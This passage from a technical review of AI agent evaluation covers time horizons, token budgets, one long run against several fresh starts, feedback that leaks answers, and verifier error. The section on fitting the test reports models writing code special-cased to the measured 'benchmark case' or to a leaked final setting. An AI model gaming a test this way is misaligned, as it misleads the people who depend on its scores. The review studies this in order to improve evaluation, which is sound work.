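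where t is the time a human expert needs, p(t) is the model's chance of success, h is the 50% horizon and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 8 hours and b is 1, the model has a 50% chance at an 8-hour task and an 80% chance at a 2-hour task, so its 80% horizon is 2 hours.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures the difficulty of a task, though people often take it to mean how long an agent can work alone, and that agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A set of a thousand one-hour mathematics problems still counts as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could do them separately. The human times used to rate the tasks come mostly from skilled contractors who are new to the material, so a two-hour task would take a new hire about two hours and may take less for someone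 who knows the project.

The horizon also mixes which tasks a model can complete at all with how reliably it completes them. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR runs each task six times under a limit on tokens and time, then checks whether the model had enough tokens. AISI measured how too few tokens can affect results by estimating 80% horizons on the short cyber exercises at several token budgets, counting only the successes that came within each budget. The leading models' horizon rose from roughly 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours at 50 million. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

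These differences are large, but they also suggest that a shortage of tokens was not the only obstacle. If it had been, the power law above implies that multiplying the budget by 20 should have multiplied the horizon by at least 20, but the horizon grew only by a factor of six or seven. This is a rough check, because the power law describes the successful run that used the fewest tokens, while the horizon is based on an 80% success rate. Still, many of the longer exercises seem to have been too hard for the models to solve consistently at any budget AISI tried.

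The token budget also affects how fast progress appears to be. AISI had earlier estimated that cyber horizons were doubling every 4.7 months, based on runs of 2.5 million tokens. For models released over the past year, it found that the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. That would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to 2.9 months, and the horizon would grow about 17-fold in a year instead of 6-fold.

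Which trend applies depends on the budget. Someone who spends 50 million tokens on each task will see faster improvement than someone who spends 2.5 million, so a forecast of what well-funded attackers could do should use the 50-million-token trend. A change in the trend means little if the testers also changed the budget along the way.

### Longer tasks are harder to measure

A large budget can reveal an ability to do long tasks only if the test contains long tasks, and by early 2026 METR was running short of them. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimated 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the test had few very long tasks and that the human completion times for these were more often guessed than measured. The model had also solved some of the hardest tasks.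 The newsletter Understanding AI points out that METR cannot put an upper limit on a model's ability without tasks that the model fails.

When models can complete most of the tasks, small decisions in the analysis also matter more. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting a statistical mistake lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% but had less effect on earlier ones. In May, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

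METR published new results on November 20, 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are growing quickly and getting harder to measure. The new test includes tasks that should take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that, with these tasks, leading models such as GPT-6 Astra have a time horizon of about a working week, and that this horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

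Longer tasks make it harder to get reliable human completion times, which time horizons depend on, because it is expensive to have several experts spend a week each on the same task. ErnestScribbler (2026), a pseudonymous forum writer, reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. METR averages the times of only the people who succeeded, and taking account of those who failed raises the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. If the human times were all too high or too low by as much as individual people typically differ, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

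The doubling time is much more robust, changing by less than 10% in every version of the reanalysis. An error that lengthens all the horizons by the same factor does not affect how fast they grow. But ErnestScribbler warns that the doubling time could be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which can't be checked with the available data.

The November test also includes work that no program can check. In one task, models designed new tests of AI systems, and Newsroom America reports that METR's researchers found none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Larger budgets might improve these results, but finding out would take a lot of expert time. If a researcher has to read every design, even a second attempt at each task doubles the work. McFadyen and colleagues could let a model submit hundreds of answers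 because a program or another model graded them.

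## When does one long run beat several fresh starts?

An evaluator can use ten million tokens for one long run at a task or split them across ten separate runs of a million tokens each. Researchers call the first *serial* allocation and the second *parallel* allocation. The choice affects the score because runs fail for different reasons. If an agent needs three million tokens to finish a task, all ten short runs will fail. But an agent that makes a bad choice early and never recovers will waste most of a long run, when it might have succeeded on a fresh start.

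### Splitting a fixed budget

To compare the two, a tester takes a total budget of B tokens, splits it into k independent runs of B/k tokens each, and counts the task as solved if any run succeeds. Let F(b) be the chance that a single run solves the task within b tokens. One run with the whole budget succeeds with probability F(B). By the pass@k formula, the k shorter runs succeed at least once with probability

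1 − (1 − F(B/k))^k.

One long run beats several fresh starts when the agent's chance of success per token rises as the run goes on. Suppose a tester can spend 10 million tokens on either one run or ten runs of one million each. If the task takes at least three million tokens, the short runs never succeed. Fresh starts do better when the chance of success per token falls during a run. For example, if an agent has a 20% chance of solving the task in its first million tokens and otherwise gets stuck for good, the long run succeeds 20% of the time, while at least one of the ten short runs succeeds 89% of the time. If an agent that hasn't yet succeeded always has a 20% chance of doing so in the next million tokens, both options have an 89% chance of success.

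### One run against ten

McFadyen and colleagues made this comparison by reanalysing the runs from their main experiment, treating the first part of each long run as a short run. The table shows averages over six models.

| Benchmark | Total budget, in tokens | One run | Ten runs | Total budget at which ten runs pull ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 10 million | 50.1% | 78.4% | about 23,000 |
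| Humanity's Last Exam | 5 million | 41.7% | 60.6% | about 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 10 million | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| FrontierMath | 10 million | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 30 million | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |

At the full budget, ten runs did better on every benchmark, but the gain was only 2.8 points on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro. With 12 FrontierMath problems, 2.8 points is about a third of one problem.

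At smaller budgets, one long run can beat several fresh starts. On SWE-Bench Pro, a single run does better than ten until the total reaches at least 23 million tokens, or 2.3 million for each of the ten. A tester who stops at 10 million tokens per task would therefore miss the slight advantage that fresh starts have at 30 million. On HealthBench, ten runs do better once each has about 2,300 tokens, roughly the length of a full answer.

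The two large gains come from benchmarks on which models answer questions without tools. Long runs on these benchmarks tend to stall early. At least 99.5% of runs on HealthBench, and 98% of runs without feedback on Humanity's Last Exam, ended because the model kept giving the same answer. Those runs left part of their token limit unused. Ten fresh starts can use more of it, so the two approaches have equal limits but don't necessarily use equal amounts of computation.

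Grading errors may also inflate the HealthBench gain. McFadyen and colleagues converted its continuous scores to passes and failures at the median score of 0.38, which would explain why a single run passes almost exactly half the time. They checked the grader against two stronger models and found that it scored 17% of answers more than 0.20 too high and 18% more than 0.20 too low. Because a task counts as solved if *any* of ten runs passes, one score that is too high can be enough, while one that is too low often makes no difference. They argue that such errors cancel out, but that applies to an average score, not to this measure. On Humanity's Last Exam the grader almost never passed a wrong answer, so the 19-point gain there is more trustworthy.

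Newer models gained less from splitting one long run into several short ones on all five benchmarks. The rank correlation between release date and gain ranged from −0.33 on SWE-Bench Pro to −0.73 on TerminalBench. All five correlations come from the same six models, so the sample is small and the results are not independent. Newer models also have less room to improve because their single runs already score higher, but that cannot explain why splitting sometimes lowered the score. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short runs than with one long one, and Opus 4.6 did worse on TerminalBench too. These models seem to have made good use of the later part of a long run.

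### How a long run keeps what it has learned

A long run has an advantage over fresh starts only if the agent can still use what it learned earlier, whether from its context, its files and notes, or a compaction summary.

On the day-long tasks of *EdgeBench*, where a continuous run beat six restarts by 6.9 points, the ByteDance team also tested how much context size matters. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 a context of either 200,000 or 1 million tokens on 42 tasks, with the same access to files and notes. The larger context led throughout, by 5.8 points after 2 hours and 4.4 points after 12.

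The gap narrowed slightly over the day, but it should have widened if the agent with the smaller context had steadily lost track of its work. This suggests that files and summaries preserved most of what the agent needed later. They did not fully replace the original text, though. The comparison held hours equal, not tokens. A model with a longer context may read far more text at each step, so the result doesn't show that a larger context is the best use of a fixed token budget.

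The effect of summarizing earlier attempts depends on the task. Yen and colleagues compared pairs of runs that differed only in whether the model saw its earlier attempts in full or in summary. On two sets of coding problems and on AdvancedIF, the test of complicated instructions, summarizing changed the success rate by less than 2 points either way. It lowered success by 6.1 points on specialist reasoning, 7.2 points on research reports and 14.4 points on HealthBench. A plausible reason is that a model can easily rewrite a short function from scratch, while a medical answer has to satisfy many criteria, and a summary may drop the wording that satisfied some of them.

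These runs had only a handful of attempts, so summarizing was optional, but it is unavoidable in a run of 10 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues used one compaction method throughout, and a better one might have made their long runs more competitive.

### When the history gets in the way

Even a complete history of earlier attempts can hurt performance. In the coding experiments of Yen and colleagues, 48% of the revisions by Qwen3 Coder Flash were exact copies of the attempt that had just failed. The figure was 6% for DeepSeek V3.2, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash never resubmitted the same code. A copy of a failed program fails the same tests again, so almost half of Qwen's extra attempts were wasted.

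Other revisions changed the wrong part of the answer. In one AdvancedIF task, the model plays an adviser on side jobs and must decline questions on other subjects. A user asks whether AI makes painting irrelevant. GPT-5.2 answered, and received feedback that it should have declined. In each of its four revisions, it kept the argument about painting and changed only the side job it recommended, from live event painting to pet portraits to commissions. Gemini 3 Flash, given the same kind of feedback, added the refusal on its third attempt and passed on its fourth.

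Yen and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 classify 842 such revisions. It judged that 22% dealt with none of the feedback, 34% with some of it and 44% with all of it. Many revisions in the last group still failed because fixing one fault broke a requirement that an earlier version had met. This happened mostly on tasks with many separate criteria.

A fresh start would avoid such damage, but it would also throw away the feedback. Models did far better with feedback than with independent attempts on the specialist reasoning tasks, even though revisions often broke earlier successes. The better remedy is to keep a copy of the best version so far. The stronger agents on *EdgeBench* did this, making one focused change at a time and going back to the saved version if the score dropped, while weaker agents more often bundled unrelated changes.

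### Why small models repeat a failed call

An agent that repeats a failed step may have ignored the error message, or it may be copying text in front of it. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, separated these explanations in six small language models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. Gumaan showed each model a command that had just failed, along with its error message, and measured how likely the model was to write the same command again.

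When the models chose among four possible commands, their average probability of choosing the one that failed rose from 0.06 before the failure to 0.54 after it. When they always wrote their most likely next token, they reproduced the failed command exactly in 19% of cases after the failure and in none before it.

Gumaan then replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement that did not reveal whether the command had worked. By this measure, 83% of the effect came from having the command's text in the context, whatever message followed it. Telling the model not to repeat itself did not help, but replacing the command with a description of what had gone wrong removed 76% of the effect.

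Deleting the failure from the context and trying again made exact repetition 2.6 times as common and did not change how many tasks the models solved. The deletion restored the context that had produced the mistake, so a model that always picks its most likely output will make the same mistake again. A fresh start therefore needs a source of variety, such as random sampling or a note about what failed. The agents in Bai and colleagues' household tasks also repeated themselves more often without their notes.

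These results may not hold for large models. The copying effect weakened as the models got bigger, even within Gumaan's narrow range of model sizes, and Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash made no exact repeats in the coding experiments.

Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, argues more generally for clearing the context before every retry. In Yang's model, the first attempt succeeds with probability p₀ and every later one with a lower probability p₁, because the failed attempt is still in the context. The chance of success within K attempts is 1 − (1 − p₀)(1 − p₁)^(K−1). Clean restarts always do better, but only because the model assumes that earlier failures hurt later attempts and leaves out anything an agent could learn from them.

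Yang's evidence is one published pair of scores for a coding agent, which solved 76.1% of tasks on the first attempt and 81.2% within three. If every attempt at every task had a 76.1% chance of success, three attempts would solve 98.6%. Yang reports that two other agents fell even further below the prediction despite fresh restarts, and attributes those gaps to differences in task difficulty. The same explanation could apply to the first agent, because a mixture of easy and nearly impossible tasks would produce the same shortfall even if history did no harm.

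### Ten rounds on the same code

People often ask coding agents for repeated changes to the same program. *EvoCode-Bench* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 agents on 26 programming projects, each with 5 to 15 rounds of requests. The agent kept its files and conversation between rounds. After each round, the test software checked every requirement still in force and ended the run if any check failed. Each agent had four tries at a project, and a round counted as passed if any of the four tries passed it.

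In one project, the agent builds a tool for processing data. For the fifteenth request, it must change how the tool fingerprints its records and add a small feature. An agent can make both changes correctly and still fail because the tool writes checksum files that it was supposed to stop producing after an earlier request.

The average pass rate fell from 46.7% in round 1 to 21.3% in round 5 and 7.7% in round 10, though the last figure is weak because only five of the 26 projects have a tenth round. The scoring rule also guarantees a decline, since an agent that fails one round gets no credit for any later round. Even if agents did not deteriorate and 82% of those remaining passed each new round, the pass rate would fall to about 7.8% by round 10. The actual share passing was 78% in round 2, 74% in round 3, 85% in round 4 and 93% in round 5. Weaker agents and harder projects drop out first,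 which probably explains the rise, but these figures do not show agents getting worse as their history grows.

Shen and colleagues also ran a control in which agents started each round from a correct solution to all earlier rounds, written by engineers. These agents passed 52% to 57% of requests in each of rounds 3 to 8, so the later requests were not much harder in themselves.

By round 5, the two conditions differed by 33 points. Shen and colleagues attribute much of the decline to the state of the agents' own code, but this overstates what the control can show, because an agent in the clean condition has to pass only round 5, while one in the continuing condition must also have passed rounds 1 to 4. They also report that 57% of the failures in continuing runs were solvable from a clean state. But their failure count must include rounds that agents never reached, because it is 886 for round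 1 and 2,931 for round 7, even though fewer runs get that far.

The agents' rankings are better evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score from a clean state, 78.9%, but scored only 44.0% when it had to build on its own work. Opus 4.7 scored 76.7% from a clean state and 54.0% when building on its own work. This suggests that maintaining a program takes skill beyond carrying out single requests, since otherwise Opus 4.6 should have stayed near the top. With 26 projects, though, the 10-point difference could be partly chance.

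The kinds of failure also suggest that history does some harm. When a request only added something new, 2.4% of failures came from breaking a feature that had worked before. When a request corrected earlier behavior, this rose to 11.2%. When a request contradicted an earlier one, 14.9% of failures came from leaving the old behavior in place. In all three groups, most failures were missed requirements.

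Shen and colleagues did not test restarts, so none of this shows that the agents should have started over. In the control, the agents were given a finished, correct program, while a real restart would give them an empty folder and all the requests so far.

### Choosing between depth and breadth

The choice depends first on the minimum length of a successful run. AISI's 20-hour network attack took at least 30 million tokens, so splitting 100 million tokens into ten equal runs would almost certainly produce ten failures. Long setup also favors a single run. So does work that accumulates, such as a large program or a partly finished proof, if the agent saves good versions and gets feedback it can act on.

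Fresh starts make more sense when a complete attempt is short and the agent soon stops producing new ideas. On HealthBench and FrontierMath, 90% of models' gains from resubmitting came within three answers. Fresh starts can also run at the same time, which shortens the wait for a result, but they need a reliable verifier to pick out the successful attempt.

An agent can also combine the two by working in one run until it stalls, then starting again with a short description of what failed. The restart experiments on AutoLab and Gumaan's results with small models offer some support for this, but McFadyen and colleagues did not test such combinations. The best rule for when to give up on a run probably differs from task to task.

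A tester does not have to choose in advance between one long run and several fresh starts. If the records show how many tokens each long run had used when it first succeeded, the tester can calculate the score for one, two or ten runs from the same data, as McFadyen and colleagues did.

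## How much of the gain comes from the feedback the test supplies?

An agent that tries again after a failure often has information that a user could not have given it. It knows at least that it failed, and in many tests it also learns which cases it got wrong or what the examiner was looking for. If real users cannot supply this information, they will get less from repeated attempts than the test suggests.

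### What a deployment would have to provide

The table orders feedback roughly by how much it reveals, using the faulty login page as the example.

| Feedback | What the agent might read | What a real deployment would need |
|---|---|---|
| None | "Your answer has been saved" | Nothing during the work, but someone must choose an answer at the end |
| Pass or fail | "Failed" | A check that recognizes a right answer |
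| Score | "3 points out of 5" | A measure of quality that matches what the user wants |
| Test output | "Login with no password: accepted. Expected: refused" | Tests that can run on the work, and the correct results |
| Critique | "The new check looks too narrow" | A person or model able to find faults |
| Critique written with the hidden marking scheme | "You handle an empty password but not a missing one" | Someone who knows every requirement and reads each attempt |

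The order is only rough, because a mistaken critique helps less than a correct "failed" result, and a detailed error message may contain most of the answer.

McFadyen and colleagues consider correctness feedback most realistic in settings like programming, where people often have tests to run, and mathematics, where they can use a proof checker. They consider it less realistic for open-ended expert questions. A doctor who asks a model about a puzzling case can't tell it whether its answer is wrong, because the doctor doesn't know the answer either. Even the last row of the table is sometimes realistic. A client who commissions a report may know exactly what it should contain, and can say what is missing if they have time to read every draft.

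### Right or wrong

The AISI study ran every task both with and without correctness feedback. The table shows how many percentage points the later answers added to the first answer's score.

| Benchmark | Without feedback | With correctness feedback | Significant effect on eventual success? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | +9.3 | +25.2 | Yes |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +12.7 | +16.0 | Yes |
| HealthBench | +12.7 | +15.7 | No |
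| TerminalBench | +8.4 | +12.4 | No |
| FrontierMath | +5.3 | +7.5 | No |

On Humanity's Last Exam, about 24% of first answers were right in both the feedback and no-feedback conditions. Resubmitting raised this to about 33% without feedback and 50% with it, so most of the gain depended on feedback that few people with a question that hard would have. On the other four benchmarks, most of the gain remained without feedback.

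The difference is probably because models had no tools on Humanity's Last Exam and so could not check their own answers. Models had no tools on HealthBench either, but the feedback there was a points total that did not show which criteria the answer had missed.

The rule that ended a run after three equivalent answers in a row probably widened the gap on Humanity's Last Exam, because a model that isn't told its answer is wrong tends to repeat it. With feedback, the model can rule that answer out and try another. Models needed about a dozen submissions to reach 90% of the gain on this benchmark, which looks partly like the result of eliminating wrong answers. The experimenters had removed the multiple-choice questions to prevent this, but an open question can also have only a few plausible answers.

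### Credit for any right answer

Even the runs without feedback got some help from the test, because a run earned credit if any of its answers was right. Suppose a model narrows a question down to four possible answers and submits each one. It gets full marks, although its final answer has only a one-in-four chance of being right. A user would receive four conflicting answers with no way to choose between them. This scoring assumes that a perfect verifier picks out the right answer at the end of the run, whether or not the agent gets feedback during it.

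When McFadyen and colleagues scored only the first or last answer in these runs, success rates fell most on HealthBench, where models reached a passing answer and then made it worse. Success rates did not fall on SWE-Bench Pro, because models tended to keep a correct repair once they had found it. The SWE-Bench Pro result must be for scoring the last answer, because scoring the first would remove the 12.7 points that resubmitting added.

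A small pilot in the same study suggests that using a second model to choose among the answers could recover much of the loss on some benchmarks. A deployment could use a selector like this, so a score that includes the selector's mistakes would be a fairer estimate of what users would get.

### More detailed feedback

Yen and colleagues varied the feedback on the same coding problems. In one condition, the model read only that its solution had failed the hidden tests. In another, it also saw the details of up to two failed tests, as in the main comparison. The table gives the share of 45 MBPP Pro problems that each model solved within five attempts.

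| Model | Independent attempts | Pass or fail | Test details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.7% | 80.7% | 98.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52.6% | 62.2% | 97.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 59.3% | 58.5% | 77.0% |
| Qwen3 Coder Flash | 45.2% | 48.1% | 67.4% |

Sonnet gained 17 points from feedback that reported only that it had failed, and 26 points on the similar HumanEval Pro problems. Apparently it could often work out what was wrong without more detail. The same feedback changed DeepSeek's and Qwen's scores by at most 3.3 points on either set. Gemini almost matched Sonnet when the feedback included the test details but trailed it by 18 points without them. A developer whose tests report only "failed" would therefore have a much stronger reason to choose Sonnet than the last column suggests.

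In a second experiment, Yen and colleagues measured how much a critique helps when its writer has seen the marking scheme. They used 30 specialist reasoning tasks, each with a list of requirements. For five models, they took the requirements that a first attempt had missed and calculated the share that the best later attempt met.

| What the model received | Missed requirements later met |
|---|---|
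| Nothing (independent attempts) | 36.5% |
| Earlier answers and a verdict of failure | 34.4% |
| A critique written without the marking scheme | 36.8% |
| A critique written with the marking scheme | 73.8% |

Attempts given the critique in the third row fixed more than a third of the faults, but independent attempts, the control in the first row, did just as well. Only the critique written with the marking scheme clearly helped.

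The two kinds of critique sometimes also differed in style, with some critics giving direct instructions and others asking leading questions. But for three of the models, both critiques consisted of questions, and access to the marking scheme still raised the repair rate by 28 to 42 points. A company that plans to have one model review another's work should therefore not expect the gains in the last row unless it can give the reviewer an equally good list of requirements.

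### When feedback contains the answer

Feedback can raise a score by giving away what the test is supposed to measure. One of the defective coding problems that Yen and colleagues removed from their main results requires a program that finds negative balances in several bank accounts. The tests call a function whose name does not appear in the task. Sonnet's first attempt used a different name and failed. The feedback showed the failed call, and Sonnet passed by copying the name without changing its logic.

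Hints written by a model with access to the solution can leak more. In *Interactive Evaluation of Large Language Models for Multi-Requirement Software Engineering Tasks*, Rontogiannis, Peyrard and colleagues (2025) had an "interviewer" model guide other models through 55 machine-learning projects. The interviewer could see a reference solution and was told to give the smallest useful hint. In one case it still named the file to change, the function to call, the dataset to load and the exact configuration, which left the other model almost nothing to work out. The models improved most on requirements about datasets and computing environments, where the only difficulty is often a missing name or location. Rontogiannis and colleagues warn that overly specific hints risk revealing the solution.

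Such a hint may be realistic, since a colleague might well say where the data is. But the score measures whether the agent can carry out an instruction rather than whether it can find the fault. To check for leakage, a tester could give the hint to a copy of the model that has never attempted the task. If that copy does as well as the one that received the hint after several failures, the earlier attempts contributed little.

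### Fitting the test

Feedback that shows only whether a score rose can eventually reveal every answer on a test. Suppose a program answers 100 yes-or-no questions at random and gets about 50 right. It then changes one answer at a time and resubmits, keeping each change only if the score rises. After trying all 100 changes, it has every answer right, but it would still get only about half of a new set of questions right.

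Statisticians call this problem *adaptive data analysis*, in which earlier results on a dataset influence what someone tries next on the same data. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, separate three sources of error. First, choosing the best of several candidates favors those that got lucky on the test. Second, testing over many rounds raises the chance of at least one mistake. Third, later candidates build on the results of earlier ones, so they become fitted to the particular test cases. Using fresh test cases in every round would remove only the third source of error.

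*Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026) derives the worst-case inflation for a search that receives k comparisons of the form "this version scored higher" from a test with N cases. This inflation is proportional to √(k/N), so four times as many comparisons double it and four times as many cases halve it.

Actual inflation is often much smaller. Sun and colleagues had a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, improve a program that classifies types of forest. In each of 200 rounds, the model proposed up to eight changes, and the software adopted the one that did best on a fixed test of 2,000 examples if it beat the current version. Over 30 runs, almost one in five adopted changes brought no improvement on 50,000 separate examples. Still, the final programs were 7.04 percentage points better than the starting one, and the reused test overstated this gain by only 0.43 points.

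This is a mild case, because the model could only adjust parts of a standard program. Gallego gave stronger models more freedom. Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 repeatedly rewrote small programs for graphics chips to make them faster. After each attempt, the models received the program's speed on a few settings, and the software kept the new version if it scored higher. At the end, Gallego ran the surviving programs once on a setting that the search had not used.

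Of 53 programs that had become at least 5% faster on the measured settings, 16 either fell short of a 5% gain on the new setting or gave wrong results there. One program by Opus ran eight times as fast as the original on the measured settings but 10% slower on the new one. It had a fast route for the measured settings, which Opus called "the benchmark case" in its notes, and a neglected route for everything else. Two of the 16 failures were harmless, because the original program already ran close to the chip's limit on the new setting.

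Nobody had asked these models to game the test, but the selection rule keeps any change that raises the score, even if it helps only on the measured cases or exploits a weakness in the scoring program. A longer run gives an agent more chances to find such a weakness, and the rising score shows it that the shortcut works. A best-so-far curve then preserves the result even if the agent later stops exploiting it. The curve alone therefore can't show whether a late jump in a long run came from a discovery about the task or about the scorer.

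### A small error rate over many attempts

A verifier that rarely accepts a wrong answer can still be likely to accept one over many attempts. If it accepts 2% of wrong answers and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one of 50 wrong answers is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%.

Extra attempts also bring extra chances of a right answer, so the overall effect depends on how hard the task is. Let p be the chance that an attempt is right, τ the chance that the verifier accepts a right answer, and f the chance that it accepts a wrong one. An attempt gets accepted with probability

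a = pτ + (1 − p)f.

If the agent stops at the first accepted answer, the chance that it ends with a right one within N attempts is

(pτ/a) × [1 − (1 − a)^N].

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) describes the two factors as the precision of acceptance and the chance that the verifier accepts any answer. More attempts increase only the second. The table shows the results for a hard task where 1% of attempts are right, and the verifier accepts every right answer and 2% of wrong ones.

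| Attempts allowed | Verifier accepts an answer | Accepted answer is right | Success with a perfect verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 26.1% | 8.8% | 9.6% |
| 50 | 78.0% | 26.2% | 39.5% |
| 200 | 99.8% | 33.5% | 86.6% |

In this task, 200 attempts almost always produce an answer that the verifier accepts, but two-thirds of the accepted answers are wrong. With ten attempts, the real success rate is still close to what a perfect verifier would allow. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* proves that this pattern is general. The success rate is nearly what a perfect verifier would give when there are few attempts, but with many attempts it reaches a limit that depends on how often the verifier accepts wrong answers.

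In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) showed the ceiling in practice with models that are now old. They used the original tests from a set of short coding problems as the verifier, and a much larger set of tests to check which accepted programs worked. Weaker models produced more programs that passed the original tests but failed the larger set. Some could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts, because too many of their accepted programs were wrong. When Stroebl and colleagues subtracted points for accepting a wrong program, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even with no penalty for making more attempts. A proof checker avoids this ceiling because it doesn't accept invalid proofs.

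Adding more tests helps only if they catch errors that the original tests miss. In *Verification Trap* (2026), the verifier wrote its own tests, but they were based on the same misunderstanding of the task as the solver's programs. With 64 candidate programs to choose from, increasing the number of tests from 5 to 30 did not change the rate of wrong choices on one set of coding problems and reduced it by only 2.6 percentage points on another.

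The 64% figure can be too pessimistic, because mistakes are rarely independent. When McFadyen and colleagues checked the grader for Humanity's Last Exam, about 96% of its disagreements with stronger graders came from 3 of the 20 questions in the sample. The grader accepted one of 2,186 wrong answers, or 0.05%. At that rate, 100 independent wrong answers would have a 4.9% chance of producing a false success. But that estimate rests on a single error, and at 0.26%, the upper end of the 95% interval, the chance would be about 23%. The chance also grows with the number of attempts, so an error rate that is low enough for ten attempts needs to be checked again before a system is allowed a thousand.

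### Defences and their costs

The most direct defence is to give the agent feedback from one set of tests and take the final score from another set whose results it never sees. *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* (2026) lists this kind of separation among the standard remedies for false positives in repeated data analysis. Hiding the tests, as *EdgeBench* does, is not enough, because the agent can still adapt to the scores it receives.

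Separate tests take more work to write, and they must differ from the practice tests in ways the agent can't guess. Three of Gallego's task descriptions accidentally revealed the final setting, and some models wrote special code for it. When Gallego removed the disclosure and repeated the search, the special code disappeared, and one program's speed on the final setting fell from 2.3 times the original to 0.7 times. A question with a single right answer can't be split into practice and final tests. For Humanity's Last Exam, a tester would have to withhold feedback, or let the agent practice on some questions and score it on others, which measures a different ability.

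Limiting submissions reduces leakage, fitting and verifier errors. If the verifier accepts 2% of wrong answers, five wrong answers have about a 10% chance of producing a false success, compared with 64% for fifty. But a limit of five would also prevent real progress on tasks that reward a longer search. This limit suits FrontierMath, where three submissions bring 90% of the gain, much better than it suits Humanity's Last Exam.

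A tester can also make the feedback less informative. Sun and colleagues describe the Ladder, a rule for competition leaderboards that releases a new score only when it is significantly better than the last. Their method, REUSE, tells the model only whether the software adopted a change after the final test, and requires stronger evidence as the search goes on. The model still gets ordinary feedback from a separate practice set. In the forest experiment, REUSE adopted no useless changes, and its final programs improved by 7.02 points, almost exactly as much as those from the careless rule.

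That result relied on a test with thousands of cases. The smallest improvement that REUSE can reliably detect is about

√(2dL/n),

where n is the number of test cases, d is the share of cases on which the old and new versions get different results, and L grows with the number of rounds and adopted changes. For eight candidates per round, a 5% overall error rate and a d of 10%, this comes to about 2.7 points in the first round with 2,000 cases. By round 100, after three adopted changes, it is about 6 points. With 100 cases, a common size for agent benchmarks, even the first change would need to improve the score by 12 points. That is impossible if the two versions differ on only 10% of the cases.

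Delaying the scores takes less work. An agent that gets no scores until the end of a run, or one combined score for every ten submissions, has less feedback to fit its work to. But it may then spend hours on an approach that an early score would have ruled out, and a test of learning from feedback loses much of its purpose. These problems are smaller when the agent can run its own practice tests while it waits.

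None of these measures shows why a score rose, so someone still has to read the winning solutions. Gallego examined all 16 programs that had failed on the new setting, and also found four that had passed only because the task description revealed that setting. This reading takes expert time, and a day-long run may produce hundreds of versions. A tester can save much of that time by starting with the versions that raised the score most.

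## Can results at a large budget be predicted from cheaper runs?

A test with a hundred attempts per task costs about a hundred times as much as a test with one, and a week-long run costs far more than an afternoon's. Evaluators would therefore like to forecast the results of expensive tests from cheaper ones. They have a good theory for independent attempts, which also explains where such forecasts fail. For long runs with feedback, they have curves that fit the data well but only a short record of predictions.

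### Why failure on a benchmark falls slowly

If each independent attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, the chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, which shrinks exponentially as k grows. At p = 50%, the chance of ten failures in a row is about 0.1%. The success rate on a whole benchmark improves much more slowly with k, because benchmarks mix easy tasks with hard ones.

Suppose the tasks' success rates cover the range from 0 to 1 evenly. The average failure rate after k attempts is then

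∫₀¹ (1 − p)^k dp = 1/(k + 1).

Making ten times as many attempts cuts the overall failure rate across tasks to about a tenth. This relationship is a *power law*, even though the failure rate on each individual task falls exponentially with the number of attempts.

The *Beta distribution* describes other mixes of tasks. Its density is proportional to p^(a−1)(1 − p)^(b−1), and a small value of a means that many tasks have success rates near zero. To find the average failure rate, we multiply this density by (1 − p)^k, which only adds k to b. The result is

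average failure = B(a, b + k)/B(a, b),

where B(a, b) is the integral of p^(a−1)(1 − p)^(b−1) from 0 to 1. For large k, this is close to a constant times k^(−a). The even spread is the case a = b = 1. The table compares the failure rates for a single task and two mixes.

| Attempts (k) | One task, p = 50% | Even spread (a = 1, b = 1) | More hard tasks (a = 0.3, b = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 77% |
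| 10 | 0.1% | 9.1% | 44% |
| 100 | practically zero | 1.0% | 22% |
| 1,000 | practically zero | 0.1% | 11% |

After 1,000 attempts, almost all the remaining failures come from tasks with success rates around one in a thousand or lower. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) gives a short general proof that if the density of success rates p near zero is about c·p^(a−1), the failure rate after k attempts approaches cΓ(a)k^(−a), where Γ is the gamma function, whatever the rest of the distribution looks like.

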